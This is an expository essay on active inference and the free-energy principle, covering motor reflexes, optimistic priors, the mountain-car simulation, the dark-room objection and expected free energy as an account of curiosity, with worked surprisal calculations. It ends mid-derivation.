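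In Parr and colleagues' account, a muscle sends the spinal cord a signal about its length and how fast that length is changing. In the cord, this signal meets the brain's prediction, and inhibitory and excitatory inputs to a motor neuron cancel out to the extent that they match. What remains is the prediction error, which makes the neuron contract the muscle. Once the signal matches the prediction, the net force is zero. To move an arm along a path, the brain sends a sequence of predicted positions and the reflexes follow them. The brain doesn't have to calculate the force each muscle needs.

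In *Reflections on agranular architecture*, Shipp, Adams and Friston (2013) argue that the main difference between seeing and moving is that a visual prediction changes to accommodate an error, while reflexes can fulfil a proprioceptive prediction directly. They think "intentions" is a better name than "commands" for the motor cortex's signals. The idea could also explain why the motor cortex has few cells in the layer that elsewhere receives errors from below. If the reflexes have already removed most of the error, little is left to send up.

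In the spinal cord, precision sets how strongly a reflex responds to a given error. Strokes that damage the descending fibres often leave people with exaggerated reflexes, and Parr and colleagues infer that one function of these fibres is to lower the precision. They point to a similar effect in stiff person syndrome, in which the immune system attacks an enzyme that nerve cells use to make an inhibitory transmitter. These disorders fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations. Parr and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers explain the stiffness after a stroke by a change in the muscle length at which the reflex begins, without reference to precision.

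### Turning down the senses

Reflexes solve only part of the problem, because signals that the arm is not moving also travel up to the brain, where they could correct the prediction before the arm moves. The theory therefore requires errors in the spinal reflex to have enough precision to move the muscle, and errors that would revise the brain's prediction to have less. Wiese argues that just before a movement, the brain must underestimate the reliability of these ascending signals, however reliable they really are. This misrepresentation is useful because the person could not move without it.

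Experiments on touch offer some support. Shergill and colleagues asked people to reproduce a force. They pressed too hard when they used their own finger, but not when they applied the force indirectly with a joystick, as one would expect if the brain turns down the sensations that accompany its own movements. People with schizophrenia are more accurate at the task, and Wiese suggests that their brains start movements partly by raising the precision of the prediction instead of lowering the precision of the senses.

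A well-established rival explanation is that the brain sends out an ordinary motor command, keeps a copy, uses the copy to predict what the movement will feel like, and dampens the predictable part of the sensation. This would also explain why most people can't tickle themselves. But Brown and colleagues (2013) object in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that people who are moving are also less sensitive to touches from an experimenter, which the copied command could not have predicted.

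The tickling experiments are harder to interpret. In 1999, Blakemore and colleagues used a robot to disturb people's attempts to tickle themselves, and found that the touch became more ticklish when it was less predictable. In 2015, Van Doorn and colleagues repeated the experiment with disturbances that people did not notice, and the touch became no more ticklish. They suspect that the disturbances in the earlier study had made people pay attention to the touch, which in active inference means giving it more precision. The 2015 result favours the active-inference account of why sensations weaken during movement, but it is weaker evidence about how movements begin, since a brain that issues ordinary motor commands could also weaken them.

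### Predictions that resist correction

The prediction of 37 degrees has to persist for as long as the animal is cold, which may be hours. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe such predictions as optimistic priors, and others call them stubborn predictions. They are optimistic because the agent expects to observe things that are good for it, such as a full stomach, and expects an environment that can provide them. They are stubborn because contrary evidence does not easily change them, so the agent has to change its observations instead.

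Bruineberg (2017), in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, shows why perception alone would not lead to action. If your shower is much too hot, the best explanation of what you feel is that the water is too hot, and further investigation will confirm it. A system built only to find the truth could stop there and get burnt. To make you reach for the tap, the brain must treat scalding water as so improbable that it cannot accept the evidence for it. Bruineberg compares the brain to a crooked scientist who is committed to the theory "I am alive" and manipulates the world whenever the data contradict it.

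The theory must explain where these priors come from, because otherwise one could explain any action by supposing that the agent predicted it. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, name several sources. Evolution has given animals very precise predictions about a few bodily quantities, such as blood sugar, which persist even through a famine. Habits become precise through repetition. People also take on expectations from their parents and peers, which can become strong enough to override bodily ones for a time, as when a hunger striker refuses food.

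Evolution is the most convincing of these sources. An animal whose brain came to accept a body temperature of 30 degrees would probably leave few descendants, which gives us an independent reason to think that the prediction of a normal body temperature is both favourable and hard to change. Habit is less helpful, because repetition can explain why a prediction is hard to change but not why it is favourable. A smoker who has lit a cigarette after dinner for twenty years may firmly expect to smoke, but there is nothing favourable about that expectation.

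An agent with optimistic priors has to keep misjudging its situation in order to improve it. The animal in the numerical example is at 35 degrees, but it believes it is at 36.8 until it warms up. If it judged its temperature accurately, it would have no reason to act. The agent is therefore wrong about the state of its body as well as the reliability of its senses. Wiese is more cautious about calling this second error a mistake. A prediction that the arm is moving becomes true once the arm moves, so it may be more like a desire than a false belief, though whether it actually is a desire is a further question.

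One possible objection is that people who are cold usually know it. A swimmer getting out of the sea in March does not think she is nearly at a normal temperature. Defenders can reply that the "belief" in the equation is a quantity in some regulatory circuit and need not be anything the swimmer thinks. This reply is reasonable for body temperature, but harder to maintain for the optimism that Van de Cruys and colleagues find at higher levels. One of their examples is a child who sees herself as a maths whiz and then discovers that she isn't very good at maths. Her view of herself must be something like an ordinary belief, since she gives it up in response to ordinary evidence.

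For such cases, Van de Cruys and colleagues say that optimism must be realistic enough to survive. Confidently expecting a treatment to relieve pain may reduce the pain, but someone who expects too much is soon disappointed and loses confidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues also cite evidence that most people think themselves better than average at complex tasks, and that depressed people may be both more realistic and less motivated. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that optimism produces the motivation. People who accomplish more may have better grounds for optimism, and depression could reduce optimism and motivation separately.

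### The mountain car

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) tested in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* whether expectations could replace rewards in a standard machine learning problem. A car in a valley has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The problem is awkward because the car must first move away from its goal, reversing up the opposite slope to gain enough momentum to reach the top. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually has to discover this by trying different actions and finding out which ones lead to reward.

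Friston and colleagues first chose where the car should end up. They then designed an artificial environment with extra forces and adjusted those forces until a car with no driver would reliably finish near that spot. In this environment, the car backed up the opposite slope and then climbed the hill without the agent doing anything.

The agent spent sixteen trials in this environment with its ability to act switched off. In each trial a random force pushed the car, and the agent observed the car's position and speed while the extra forces returned the car to the goal. The agent already had the correct form of the equations for the car's motion and only had to learn the numbers in them. By the end, it expected forces in the environment to carry the car up the hill.

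Next, Friston and colleagues removed the extra forces, let the agent act, and switched off its learning. The car would no longer reach the top by itself, so the agent's predictions about its motion were wrong. The agent's calculations included no representation of reward. It acted to remove the prediction errors, and in doing so drove the car backwards up the opposite slope and then up to the goal. It kept applying a little force to stop the car from sliding back. When the researchers added an unexpected wind, the agent counteracted it and hardly left its path.

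Friston and colleagues also gradually lowered the precision of the expectations that the agent had learned. At first the car became hesitant, rocking back and forth until it had more than enough momentum. With still less precision, it moved back and forth at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it stopped working against gravity. They compare this to Parkinson's disease and suggest that dopamine may signal precision in the brain. As in the temperature example, action depended on precision, but here the action was a whole sequence of movements.

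But much of the result came from the training, which gave the agent expectations about both the destination and the detour that makes the problem hard. Friston and colleagues had found both by adjusting the artificial forces before the agent acted. They concede that "we have done all the hard work", but reply that the agent never had to work out what to do, because "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". This is a fair description of the simulation, but it limits what we can conclude about animals, because a young mouse learns to walk to its food without first being carried there repeatedly.

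Switching off learning also mattered, because an agent that kept revising its model could have learned that the valley doesn't carry cars uphill, and its expectation of reaching the top might have faded. Junker and colleagues cite the simulation as one that assumes a beneficial environment. The simulation shows that an agent can turn a firm expectation into skilled movement, even against a wind, but not how an agent could acquire useful expectations in a world that doesn't already satisfy them.

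In another simulation in the same paper, Friston and colleagues gave an agent the expectation that it would move endlessly around a chaotic, looping path, in an environment where it would otherwise have come to rest. With enough precision, it moved around the path. The same mechanism would fulfil a pointless expectation as well as a useful one, so explaining why animals seek food rather than chaotic loops requires looking at where their expectations come from.

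### Set points and the least surprising action

Some researchers think this is better described without predictions. William Powers set out perceptual control theory in a 1973 book, arguing that organisms act to keep their perceptions close to set points. In the temperature example, such a controller would compare 35 with 37 and act on the error of 2, without needing to believe that the body was at 36.8. Parr and colleagues regard the theories as largely compatible, and show that their equations reduce to those of a simple set-point controller if the body responds to action very quickly. Mansell and colleagues disagree in a 2025 paper, *The prediction illusion*. Active inference has an advantage when signals are unreliable. If the reading of 35 had a precision of only 0.1, the push would fall from 1.8 to about 0.2, so one bad reading would cause little reaction. A simple set-point controller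 would respond in full unless someone added a filter. Where signals are reliable, though, the set-point description is simpler and does not require the agent to hold a false belief.

In *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get*, a LessWrong post, Christopher King (2025) tries to explain action through predictions without requiring them to be mistaken. King quotes a writer who complains that if you are freezing outdoors, "you naturally predict that you will be a comfortable temperature" isn't a reasonable use of the word "predict". King replies that the prediction is about the future. You know you are cold, but you expect to be comfortable soon, and the most probable way for that to happen is that you are about to go inside. Going inside is therefore the least surprising thing you could do now. If you do it, all your beliefs turn out to be true, including the belief that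 you were cold.

King's reading depends on counting your own actions among the things you sense. An action cannot immediately change what you see or hear, but you sense immediately that you are performing it. So for King, an agent minimises surprise by picking the action that is most probable under its model at that moment, which need not be the action that leads to the fewest surprises later.

In King's example, you can go left into a dark room or right into a room with good food, but you don't know which food. Suppose your model gives going right a probability of 0.9 and going left 0.1. Going right then has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and going left 2.303. If there are twenty equally likely dishes, finding out which one it is will add another 2.996 nats, while the dark room will add nothing. Going right therefore produces more surprisal over the whole episode, 3.101 nats against 2.303. But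 the action is all you can choose now, and going right is less surprising, so you go right.

This removes the need for some of the false beliefs, but it is not quite the theory that Parr and colleagues describe. For them, a prediction need not be about the future and usually concerns the input arriving now, but King holds that even the motor cortex predicts where the muscles will be a fraction of a second later. King also gives an example of a false belief about the present. While eating, King thought there was still food to chew after swallowing all of it, and so bit down on nothing rather than putting more food in to make the belief true.

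On King's reading, what an agent does depends heavily on the probabilities it assigns to its own actions. You go right because your model assigns a high probability to going right, and in King's example it does so because you like food. If the model had assigned a probability of 0.9 to going left, the same rule would have sent you into the dark room. One reader commented that, on this reading, active inference closely resembles existing methods that treat reinforcement learning as a kind of inference, and so does little to narrow down which algorithms the brain uses.

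## Why would an agent that minimises surprise leave a dark room?

The dark room in King's example comes from the best-known objection to the strong reading. If people had a basic drive to reduce surprise, the objection goes, they should shut themselves in such a room and stay there, but hardly anyone wants to live like that. Some writers conclude that people must want something besides less surprise, while others think the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means.

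An idea like the dark room appeared in the literature before anyone treated it as a problem. In 1992 the mathematician David Mumford wrote that the cortex was in some sense striving for perfect prediction, "like the oriental Nirvana", in which new stimuli cause hardly a ripple. Klein (2018) notes in *What do predictive coders want?* that Mumford offered this as an observation, not an objection.

### Thornton's dilemma

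Chris Thornton of the University of Sussex first raised a different objection. In *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle*, Thornton (2010) argued that Friston's account was circular, because an agent could form an internal structure matching its environment only if it already had that structure. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, replied that natural selection could shape a model's structure over many generations, much as learning shapes the connections in a brain. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) continued the argument in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a dialogue between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

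In the dialogue, Thornton imagines going to a football match and finding all the players running round the edge of the pitch. This is strange at a football match but normal at an athletics meeting, so Thornton could adapt by deciding that it is an athletics meeting. How surprising the runners are depends on how Thornton interprets the event. A theory that agents reduce their surprise therefore has to explain which interpretation they use and where they got it.

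One way to avoid the question is to suppose that agents have no interpretation and go only by how often each kind of raw input arrives. The hypothesis then predicts very stupid behaviour, because an agent would do best to block out its senses, or move to the nearest dark room and never leave. The other way is to let the theorist give the agent any interpretation at all. Some interpretation will make the dark room surprising, so the room causes no trouble, but Thornton complains that the hypothesis has become true by definition, which would mean it predicts nothing.

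### Surprise relative to a model

Friston's main reply is that staying in the dark room seems to minimise surprise only if surprise is calculated from the input alone. Friston, Thornton and Clark write H(s) for the entropy of the input, which measures how varied it is regardless of what anyone expects, and H(s|m) for the average surprise of that input under the agent's model, *m*. If you arrive for a match and find the ground empty and silent, the input has very low entropy, but you will be surprised until you realise you have come a day early.

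Suppose an agent observes only light or darkness, and its model gives light a probability of 0.9. Each observation of light has a surprisal of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, and each observation of darkness has one of −ln 0.1, or 2.303 nats. In permanent darkness, the agent's surprisal therefore averages 2.30 nats. Where light comes 90% of the time, it averages 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.33 nats. An agent with this model therefore lowers its average surprise by leaving the dark room for a place like this.

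| Place | Entropy of the input alone | Average surprise if the model gives light 0.9 | Average surprise if the model gives darkness 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dark | 0 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Light 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| Always lit | 0 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The last column describes an animal that belongs in the dark. Friston points out that troglophiles have evolved to live in caves, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect long periods in the dark, though a human does not. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) argue in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* that the distinction between the two entropies resolves the dark-room problem, which they call "merely a misapprehension".

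The reply answers the objection as people usually state it. But it avoids the first half of Thornton's dilemma by accepting that agents come with substantive expectations, which leads to the second half. Friston says that a dark-room agent can exist only if some creature can survive indefinitely in a dark room, and then that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist." He calls this tautology deliberate and compares it to natural selection, where an animal is here because it is fit and is fit because it is here.

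Klein rejects the comparison because existing and being well adapted are different things. A fish made sterile by pollution might live as long as before, but its fitness would be zero. Natural selection explains a great deal because it concerns differences in reproduction, and Klein finds little about reproduction in the free-energy principle.

Later in the dialogue, Friston qualifies the admission. He calls it a truism that agents often visit unsurprising states, but says the free-energy principle explains how they do this. Agents can calculate only free energy, so they have to infer what is causing their sensations, and in his view this explains why animals perceive at all. Klein agrees that animals must do something like this but thinks the point is uncontroversial, since Leibniz was probably the last major philosopher to deny that adaptive action needs causal contact with the outside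 world.

### Four robots at a football match

Thornton argues for the second half of the dilemma by imagining four camera robots, MIN1 to MIN4, that film football. All four minimise surprise, but each assigns probabilities differently. A blob of pink pixels then appears in the top right-hand corner of the picture.

MIN1 calculates probabilities from the way light falls on solid objects. Pink is possible but unlikely in a stadium, so MIN1 is moderately surprised, and it crashes into a barrier while moving to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. MIN2 uses only the overall statistics of the image, which make a picture of blobs the least surprising kind, so it does nothing. MIN3 compares neighbouring pixels and considers a patch without texture very improbable. It wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, where its surprise is as low as it can be. MIN4 understands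 the world much as people do. It recognises that the blob is a pink elephant standing on the pitch, and flees.

Clark answers that the choice between such robots is constrained, because if only robots that behave in certain ways survive and reproduce, selection will favour some ways of assigning probabilities over others. Friston goes further, saying that only one of the possible robots will have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it.

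But this doesn't follow. When statisticians compare models by how improbable the data are under each, they use the same data for every model, whereas the robots choose their own data by moving around. MIN3 does very well by its own measure once it is in front of the flag. A robot that gave darkness a probability of 1 and never left a dark cupboard would do better still, with an average surprise of exactly zero. Its designer would scrap it because it films no football, and an animal like it would starve, though neither would have too much surprise by its own measure. Friston could say that a starving animal is leaving the states typical of its kind, but that measures surprise against the states in which such animals have lived, not against the animal's own model.

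Clark also doubts that free energy can settle what environment the robots are competing in or over what period to average their surprise. Many animals share a wood, each adapted in its own way, so it is unclear what would make one of them the best. Friston replies that their only job is to keep free energy low over time, and that one could in principle rank woodland animals by the entropy of their sensations. This gives "best" a meaning, but one of little use to a biologist, since it might well rank a hibernating dormouse above a fox.

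The three still disagree at the end. Clark accepts that a dark room doesn't attract creatures like us, but says that we then have to explain how we came to be that way. Clark suspects that much of the answer will be accidents of evolution and culture that no principle could supply, while Friston thinks that the mathematics already covers them. Thornton still thinks that surprise depends on the observer, and cannot see how such a quantity could pick out a unique best agent for each environment. Friston promises to look for a better model if, "in a few years time", there are no plausible accounts of faculties such as planning, exploration and self-awareness that appeal only to free-energy minimisation.

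### Getting used to the dark

The calculation with light and darkness assumed that the agent kept giving light a probability of 0.9 however long it sat in the dark. Suppose instead that it learns. It starts as if it had already made ten observations, nine of light and one of darkness, and estimates the probability of darkness as the share of its observations that have been dark.

The agent's first observation in the dark room has a surprisal of 2.30 nats. After ten dark observations, 11 out of 20 have been dark, so the next has a probability of 0.55 and a surprisal of 0.60. After 90, the surprisal of the next one is 0.09, and after 990 it is 0.009. Even with the high early values included, the first 90 observations in the dark have a total surprisal of 28.2 nats, less than the 29.3 that 90 observations in the place with light 90% of the time would have had under the original model. The dark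 room's advantage keeps growing from then on.

So an agent that learns well has a reason to stay in the dark once it has been there for a while, and it might have a reason to go in if it could foresee how quickly it would adjust. To avoid this result, a defender of surprise minimisation has to say that learning does not easily change the expectation of light. That is plausible for a species whose eyes and daily rhythms depend on daylight. But people seem to learn to expect darkness without coming to like it. Someone who has lived in the far north of Norway for forty years is not surprised by a dark afternoon in December, and may still want to fly to Spain for the sun.

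Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, trace the paradox to the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. They define the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it did nothing but minimise its weighted prediction errors, and they study it with a simulated agent. In the calculation above, the dark room becomes comfortable because the agent's model becomes more accurate, which supports their diagnosis. Buckley's earlier simulated agent moved away from a heat source because it falsely assumed that its temperature would drift towards 4. An agent with a suitably inaccurate model can therefore avoid the dark room, but this does not explain why animals have the inaccuracies that keep them alive rather than any of the countless others.

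### A light that never goes off

Friston's reply rules out the dark room, but the table shows another difficulty with it. A permanently lit room is just as dull, yet its average surprise is 0.11 nats, lower than the 0.33 of the varied place. Each extra percentage point of light lowers the average by about 0.02 nats, all the way to 100%, so an agent that expects light nine-tenths of the time should want light all the time.

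Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, divides the dark-room problem into three parts. The "negative problem" is that reducing surprise seems to mean avoiding stimulation, and model-relative surprise deals with it. The "positive problem" is that an agent which only seeks what it expects seems to have no reason to play, explore or take advantage of good luck. Sims borrows examples from Gershman and Daw, who ask whether a wolf that finds a sudden abundance of deer should eat only its usual amount, and whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket. The "triviality problem" is Thornton's worry that a theory with enough expectations could fit any behaviour.

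The usual answer for the permanently lit room is that the agent's model must predict change. Friston says in the dialogue that a model of a changing world has to include "itinerant wandering through sensory states". The model in the table cannot predict change because it treats each observation separately, regardless of order.

Suppose an agent checks every twelve hours whether its surroundings are light or dark, and its model gives a probability of 0.9 that each observation will differ from the last. Where light and darkness alternate every twelve hours, each observation has a surprisal of 0.105 nats. In a room that is always lit or always dark, each observation repeats the last and has a surprisal of 2.303 nats, so the agent avoids both rooms. If its model specified only that light and darkness are equally common, every observation in all three places would have a surprisal of 0.693 nats,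 and the agent would have no basis for preferring one place to another.

This is an improvement, and it has some biological support. Sims notes that mammalian eyes respond to changing patterns of light, so a complete absence of change might be surprising to a mammal. But the agent would be equally content in a windowless room with a lamp on a twelve-hour timer. If its model predicted more complicated changes, a more complicated timer could produce them.

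Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, thinks this is true of any goal defined purely in terms of information. An agent that wanted to maximise its successful predictions, for example, might spend its life arranging small coloured tiles into ever larger patterns and learning to predict each one. Clark says that people generally escape such traps because they live among other people, who keep inventing new music, games and theories to get used to. On this view, people's social and intellectual history explains most of what they do with their time. Clark accepts this, but it means that the drive to reduce surprise explains much less than it does on the strong reading.

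Sims offers another answer to the positive problem. Winning the lottery is improbable for a poor person, but a deeper expectation of having enough to eat could still lead them to cash the ticket. This seems right about the ticket, but it is less clear what deeper expectation leads a well-fed person to learn an instrument. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead that an agent that must keep surprise low for a long time has a reason to explore now.

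Sims also considers giving up the idea that all motivation comes from reducing surprise. A brain might have a separate system that learns by trial and error to seek rewards, and this system would take the agent out of the dark room without relying on predictions. That would solve every part of the problem. But many people like predictive processing because it explains perception and action by a single mechanism, and under this proposal it would no longer do so.

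### Can a starving agent predict its hunger?

The most natural response is that anyone who stayed in a dark room would get hungry. This is Hohwy's main point when he argues that the problem misreads the free-energy principle, which is about keeping an organism in its expected states on average and over the long run. A dark room helps only for a while, because you will soon need food and eventually the council will turn off the gas. Hohwy adds that the brain expects the world to keep changing, so even someone who retreats to a dark room after a long day will gradually lose confidence that it is the right place to be. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind*, a post on a philosophy blog, makes a similar argument and includes loneliness among the states that people do not expect in the long run.

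Sims explains how this might work in the body. A hungry or thirsty animal acts because the signals about its blood sugar or hydration differ from those its brain predicts, just as the cold animal in the previous section acted on an error about its temperature. The dark room seems unsurprising only if one considers sight and hearing alone.

Klein objects that hunger in a dark room is perfectly predictable. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote Klein's description of lying there with closed eyes: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". None of this need be surprising. Klein thinks the theory has explained only how we predict hunger, not how it motivates us.

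How surprising hunger is depends on which probability the agent uses. Suppose its model gives hunger a probability of 0.05 at a random moment, because the agent usually has enough to eat. Hunger then has a surprisal of 3.00 nats, and the agent has a reason to look for food. But suppose the same model gives hunger a probability of 0.99 after a day without food. An agent that knows it has gone a day without food can use this second probability, and its hunger then has a surprisal of only 0.01 nats. Hohwy and Sims need hunger to surprise the agent even when the agent should expect it. They therefore need the optimistic priors of the previous section, which let an animal keep predicting a full stomach however long it has gone without food.

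Clark tries to give a fuller account of what such a prediction is. Signals about the state of the body alter the precision of other prediction errors, so that when blood sugar is low, food-related errors have a stronger influence on action. Older structures beneath the cortex help set these precisions. Clark regards "expecting to find food" as shorthand for this arrangement. This makes the theory more believable as biology. However, the animal now leaves the room because a set of circuits treats low blood sugar as urgent, and a critic might reasonably call that a drive.

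Hohwy's appeal to the long run also does little to explain when an agent should get up. In the 2020 note *Predictive Processing: Avoiding the elephant in the room*, Klein observes that survival problems are often urgent, and that an answer in the long run is no use when a lion is approaching. Klein cites Conant and Ashby, whose theorem about good regulators Friston uses in the dialogue. They called regulation that reacts to errors "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method". Because it is inferior, animals evolve ways to act before an error occurs. Someone who goes shopping on Friday because the shops close for the weekend isn't yet hungry, so has no hunger error to correct.

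Bodily signals may explain why people leave an ordinary dark room, but Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, propose a redesigned room that meets every bodily need. Their Homeostatic Room has a drip that supplies the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat that keeps the temperature comfortable, and similar devices for the body's other needs. If what an organism expects depends on what keeps its body stable, this room should be ideal for it, yet Sun and Firestone doubt that people would stay.

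They are probably right. A patient on a drip in a warm, quiet hospital ward is in nearly this situation, and most patients want to go home. A defender could say that people also predict seeing their friends and going for walks, and that these predictions would fail in the room. Sun and Firestone anticipate this reply, and suspect that it reintroduces desires by calling them predictions.

### "I predict that I will leave"

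An agent can predict its hunger perfectly and still have a reason to leave if it also predicts its own behaviour. Suppose its model assigns a probability of 0.95 to getting up and finding food after a day in the dark. Getting up then has a surprisal of 0.05 nats, and staying has one of 3.00 nats. Friston has also given this kind of answer, saying that a dark room is surprising "because we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". The prediction might be innate and might resist evidence.

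Sun and Firestone agree that this gets the agent out of the room, but they object that it faces a dilemma. If "I predict that I will leave" is a claim about predictions that people really have, it may well be false, because it is far from obvious that we predict how long we will stay in rooms. If it means only that something in us disposes us to leave, it is trivially true, and the same reasoning would explain any behaviour. On that reading, we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and we give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds. If people habitually sat in dark rooms, we could say that they predicted that too.

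They compare this to a dispute in the 1950s about behaviourism, the view that an animal's past rewards and punishments explain its behaviour. B. F. Skinner held that such reinforcement could explain everything people do, including their use of language. Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when alone, and that children imitate the noises of cars and aeroplanes, although nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that these activities are self-reinforcing. Chomsky replied in 1959 that if a person plays whatever music he likes because he finds it reinforcing, the word "reinforcement" no longer explains anything.

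The comparison is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that every appeal to self-prediction is empty. Hohwy, responding to the general worry about triviality, says that researchers should have independent evidence for a prior before using it in an explanation. They have such evidence that people expect light to come from above and objects to move fairly slowly, so they can use these expectations to explain other things people see. To explain leaving the dark room in the same way, they would need evidence that people predict they will leave, beyond the fact that they do. They could, for example, change what people expect about their own behaviour while keeping the room equally pleasant, and see whether they stay longer.

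Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that ordinary psychological explanations are circular too, such as saying that we do charitable things "because we want to act charitably". They claim that predictive processing can go further, since it describes how people learn their goals and when they give them up. They also call the theory highly testable, because once a researcher has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything the organism does must follow from reducing its prediction error over the long term.

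Still, that is a test only if the researcher specifies the initial expectations before looking at the behaviour. Otherwise one can always choose expectations that fit. Clark himself cites a formal result by Lawrence Brown that any behaviour is optimal under some set of priors, however bizarre. Explanations by desire can go wrong in the same way if we infer a new desire from each new action. The risk is smaller when we know about the desire from other sources, as we often do. If a colleague has complained for weeks about the windowless basement office, we aren't inventing a motive when we say she moved upstairs because she wanted daylight.

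It is also hard to make the prediction firm enough. Sun and Firestone, drawing on Klein, consider someone who supposedly has an unrevisable prediction that they drink when thirsty. That person will still go without water if they learn that it is unsafe, or if it is a fast day. An unrevisable prediction could hardly have included these exceptions from the start, since nobody is born knowing about fast days. And a prediction with enough exceptions just describes how the person behaves. The prediction about dark rooms would need many exceptions too, since people willingly go to cinemas, work in photographic darkrooms and sleep in dark bedrooms.

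Seth and colleagues offer the familiar defence that the free-energy principle is a framework, not a testable hypothesis. Sun and Firestone grant that this may be true, but reply that reinforcement wasn't a testable hypothesis either, and one could still show that it failed to capture everything about people. They ask which mental phenomena the new framework is useful for. Klein concluded in 2018 that the principle might avoid the dark room, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world, like a frictionless plane in physics. Sims is willing to accept this, since idealised laws are very useful in physics. But a frictionless plane is useful because we know roughly how real surfaces differ from it, and nobody has yet said how far real motives differ from the ideal of minimising surprise.

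### Godfrey-Smith's version

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated the dark-room objection in *Living on Earth* (2024), arguing that anyone who really wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room or come out as little as possible. He points out that few animals find this appealing and that it is a biological dead end, and concludes that perception and action cannot be only for reducing surprise.

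Lundh answered in March 2026 that this criticism does not undermine the free-energy principle. Like Friston, Lundh points out that surprise is relative to a model. Lundh adds that human models contain preferences as well as predictions, including a preference for light and an interest in looking around. However, Lundh thinks the objection shows the need for a much more detailed account of what generative models contain.

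This works as a defence of the principle, because the principle does not specify which states an agent should find surprising. It supports the strong reading less well. If the preference for light is just a high probability that the model gives to light, then the agent should be willing to sit in the permanently lit room, and it may lose the preference after enough time in the dark. If the preference is something more, the agent has a motive besides avoiding surprise, as Godfrey-Smith argued. Lundh seems to lean towards the second view, writing that "prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions".

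## Does reducing future surprise explain curiosity?

An agent in a dark room cannot use variational free energy to decide whether to leave, because the formula requires an observation and the agent hasn't yet seen what is outside. Proponents of active inference therefore have the agent score each plan by its expected free energy, which it calculates by predicting what it might observe and how probable each observation is. The agent favours the plans with the lowest scores. A plan scores lower if it is likely to lead to preferred outcomes, and also if it is likely to teach the agent something. Many proponents think that favouring informative plans explains curiosity, and so answers the complaint that a surprise minimiser would never look for anything new.

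### Likely and preferred outcomes

An early version of the score appears in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, where Schwartenbeck and colleagues argue that minimising surprise doesn't just permit exploration but requires it. They compare two probability distributions. One, q(o), gives the probability of each outcome if the agent follows the plan. The other, p*(o), describes the agent's preferred outcomes, with high probabilities for those it wants. The value of a plan is minus the divergence of the first from the second:

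value = −D(q(o) ‖ p*(o)) = H[q(o)] + Σ q(o) ln p*(o).

H[q(o)] is the entropy of the likely outcomes, which increases as they become more varied. The second term is expected utility, if the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability. An outcome with a preferred probability of 0.5 then has a utility of −0.69, and one with 0.01 has a utility of −4.61. The agent does not revise these preferences with experience, so it can't get used to the dark as the learning agent in the previous section did.

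Schwartenbeck and colleagues use the formula to explain why people care more about variety when they buy a chocolate bar than when they buy a car. Suppose a customer likes three chocolate bars equally, so each has a preferred probability of 1/3. Buying the same one every time has a value of −1.10, while picking evenly at random has a value of 0, the highest possible. If another customer gives one bar 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, always buying the favourite (−0.11) is much better than picking evenly at random (−0.93). People's preferences among cars are usually more like the second customer's, so variety matters less.

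The second customer can do even better by buying the favourite only nine times in ten and splitting the other purchases between the remaining two, which raises the value to 0. Psychologists call this probability matching, and people often do it in choice experiments. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (2021) counts the fact that scores of this kind can explain such behaviour as a point in their favour.

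However, probability matching is odd behaviour for a surprise minimiser. Measured against the customer's own preferences, average surprisal is 0.11 nats if they always buy the favourite and 0.39 nats if they buy it nine times in ten. The divergence equals average surprisal minus the entropy of the outcomes, so an agent can lower it by making its outcomes more varied, even if this also raises average surprisal.

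This gives a new answer to the problem of the permanently lit room. An agent that gives light a probability of 0.9 and minimises average surprisal should prefer that room to a place that is lit 90% of the time. If we instead treat those probabilities as preferences and score each place by its divergence from them, the lit room scores 0.11 and the varied place scores 0. The agent then chooses the varied place, but it does so because it is no longer trying to make its average surprisal as low as possible.

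### Variety and information

A television tuned to static never shows the same picture twice, but nobody learns anything from watching it. The 2013 score would reward the variety all the same. In 2015, Friston and colleagues introduced a version with a second term, which penalises this kind of uninformative variety. *Active inference and learning* calls the two terms risk and ambiguity:

G = D(q(o) ‖ p*(o)) + Σ q(s) H[p(o|s)].

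G is the expected free energy of a plan, and lower is better. Risk is the divergence from the 2013 score. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about its observation if it knew the hidden state, averaged over the states the plan might lead to. When the television shows static, knowing everything about it that the agent's model includes would not make the agent any less uncertain about the next picture, so the ambiguity is high.

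Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, show step by step that this is equivalent to a formula in which information appears directly. Writing out the divergence gives

G = −Σ q(o) ln p*(o) − { H[q(o)] − Σ q(s) H[p(o|s)] }.

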